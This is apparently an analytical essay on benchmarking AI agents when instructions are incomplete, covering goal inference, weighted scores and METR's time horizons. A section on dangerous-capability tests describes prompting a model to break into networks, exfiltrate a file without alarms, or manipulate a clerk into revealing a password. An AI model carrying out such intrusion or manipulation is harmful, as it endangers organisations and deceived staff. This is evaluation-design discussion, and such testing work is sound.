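The labels don't always show how an agent got its answer. Kimi K3, another of the models, asked for only 15.9 per cent of the details that only the user knew, yet it met 39.3 per cent of the requirements that depended on them. Ning and colleagues averaged the two figures differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Either the model guessed well or the reviewers overlooked some clues. A run in which the agent can't ask anything would show how often guessing works, so the tester could allow for it.

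Ning and colleagues changed user histories that gave weak or mixed evidence until they supported a clear preference. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the hardest judgements, such as what to do when the probability of a preference is 0.56. A test of goal inference should keep some of those cases and score the probabilities the model assigns.

A human panel can help label the gaps. If most people given the message and files name the right city, a system could infer it too. If most of them ask which city is meant, the gap should be labelled as one to ask about. If nobody raises the matter, as might well happen with the rules that AM-Bench removed without trace, a failure isn't evidence about the system's understanding. The tester should still count these cases separately, because a model may detect gaps that the panel missed.

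### What a combined score hides

Readers will want one number at the end of all this. Suppose that system A scores 80 when it has complete instructions and 30 when it doesn't, while system B scores 70 and 50. If incomplete tasks make up a share $w$ of the total weight, their combined scores are

$$A = 80(1-w) + 30w = 80 - 50w, \qquad B = 70(1-w) + 50w = 70 - 20w.$$

The two are equal when $10 = 30w$, so B overtakes A once incomplete tasks carry more than a third of the weight:

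| Weight of incomplete tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 68 |
| 33.3% | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| 50% | 55 | 60 |
| 80% | 40 | 54 |

The systems are the same in every row. An office whose staff fill in a detailed form for every trip should buy A, and a manager who sends five-word messages should buy B. If both relied on a published average, they would choose the same system.

The weight at which one model overtakes another varies widely. On AM-Bench's published scores, DeepSeek V4 Flash overtakes GPT-5.6 Sol when incomplete tasks have about 19 per cent of the weight, and GLM-5.3 overtakes Sol at about 69 per cent. A plain average over the benchmark's seven versions would give incomplete tasks 86 per cent of the weight, because six of the seven are incomplete.

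Even B's score of 50 on incomplete tasks could come from good inference, good questions or lucky guesses. A company that wants an agent to work overnight, when nobody is awake to answer its questions, should care mainly about inference. It would learn more from the separate results than from any weighted average.

### Tests of dangerous capability

A test of whether a model can help somebody break into a company's network should state the goal in full, because a determined attacker will name the target, explain what counts as success, correct the model's misunderstandings and try again. If the tester's request is vague and the model misreads it, the developer may conclude that the model is safe when two more sentences would have let it succeed. For system A, the relevant score is therefore 80, and a combined score of 55 would understate the danger.

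The over-cooperative simulator also becomes useful here, because an attacker has every reason to volunteer information and none to make the model guess.

A prompt can state the goal without supplying the method. "Copy this file from this server without setting off the alarm" is a complete goal, but a list of the commands to type would do the model's work for it.

Some misusers don't know enough to describe what they need, and a model might help them most by turning a vague ambition into a plan. A tester can study this with real beginners. It makes sense to test the model with an expert's complete instructions first, since a model that fails with those is unlikely to succeed with a beginner's vague ones.

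Understanding people can be dangerous, as it is in a con artist. The tester can state the model's goal completely, such as "get this clerk to reveal the password", and leave the model to work out what the clerk wants, fears and believes. Goal inference belongs in this test because the model can use it to manipulate the clerk, even though it doesn't need to infer what the attacker wants.

An evaluation meant to catch accidents should use vague instructions from well-meaning users. An agent that deletes the wrong files has usually been given a request like "remove the old one", and a test that names the exact files would not reveal the problem.

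### Forecasts of automation and METR's time horizons

Someone forecasting which jobs AI could take over needs results on tasks with incomplete instructions, because most jobs involve working out what a manager or client wants. The best-known figures in such forecasts are METR's time horizons. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

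These figures come almost entirely from fully specified work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as "self-contained and well-specified", mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. METR designs them this way to be fair to both the models and the human professionals it times, who get the same instructions. It compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a freelancer or a new employee. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and have results that no program can score.

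Automatic scoring creates a further bias. In a note on the limitations of its time horizons, METR (2026) observes that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, and that developers train models extensively on such tasks. Models have therefore had much more practice at work that resembles the test than at interpreting a vague email.

METR has tried to estimate how much this matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizons, scores tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel or has limited resources. The forum post *the length of horizons* quotes the main result, a slope of −0.081, which means that for each additional factor, models succeeded about 8 percentage points less often than the length of the task would predict. Success rose at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks. The post objects that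 none of the tasks was very messy, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15 of the factors. Messiness also covers much more than unstated intent, so the slope doesn't show how much a missing requirement lowers the success rate.

A paired test could. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, which we can write as

$$P = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big),$$

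where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take an imaginary model with a horizon of 16 hours and $\beta = 0.5$. A two-hour task is three halvings shorter than 16 hours, so the model succeeds on such tasks with probability $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82 per cent. Now suppose that leaving out part of the instructions lowers this to 50 per cent, with an equivalent shift at every other length. The model's horizon on incomplete tasks is then two hours, an eighth of the headline figure. A fairly ordinary drop in success makes an enormous difference to the horizon, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

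The effect on a forecast's dates would be smaller. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If horizons on incomplete tasks are growing just as fast, an eightfold gap would take three doublings, or about 11 months, to close.

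Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons are not growing nearly as fast on real work as on benchmarks. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam finds that the gap has been widening. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, horizons on real work would lag behind the extrapolated ones by about a year and a half, and if it widened, the lag would be longer.

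The comparison has weaknesses. Naam converted the long horizons from a general capability index, and work inside a company differs from METR's tasks in many ways besides how complete the instructions are. Naam also lists the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15 per cent of them are, a model has to complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, which makes its horizon at that level look very short. Still, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that benchmark leaders fall short at real work. Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index.

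METR's November report also covers more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models may have been unable to design a good evaluation, or they may not have known what METR's researchers would find useful. Giving only some of the models the researchers' criteria would help separate these explanations.

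To make a forecast, METR would also need a different human comparison. An employee who has worked for the same manager for ten years may need two minutes to interpret a request that a freelancer would need an hour of questions to understand. If a model is to replace the employee, the forecaster should time the employee, with all the context the job provides, and let the model read any records of that context. The time either of them spends asking questions should count as part of the task.

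METR can keep its current time horizons, because it prioritizes measurements that help assess risks from autonomous AI, and stating the goal completely is right for that purpose. It could also publish a horizon for tasks with incomplete instructions. A forecaster could then weight the two by how often people in a given job receive complete instructions.
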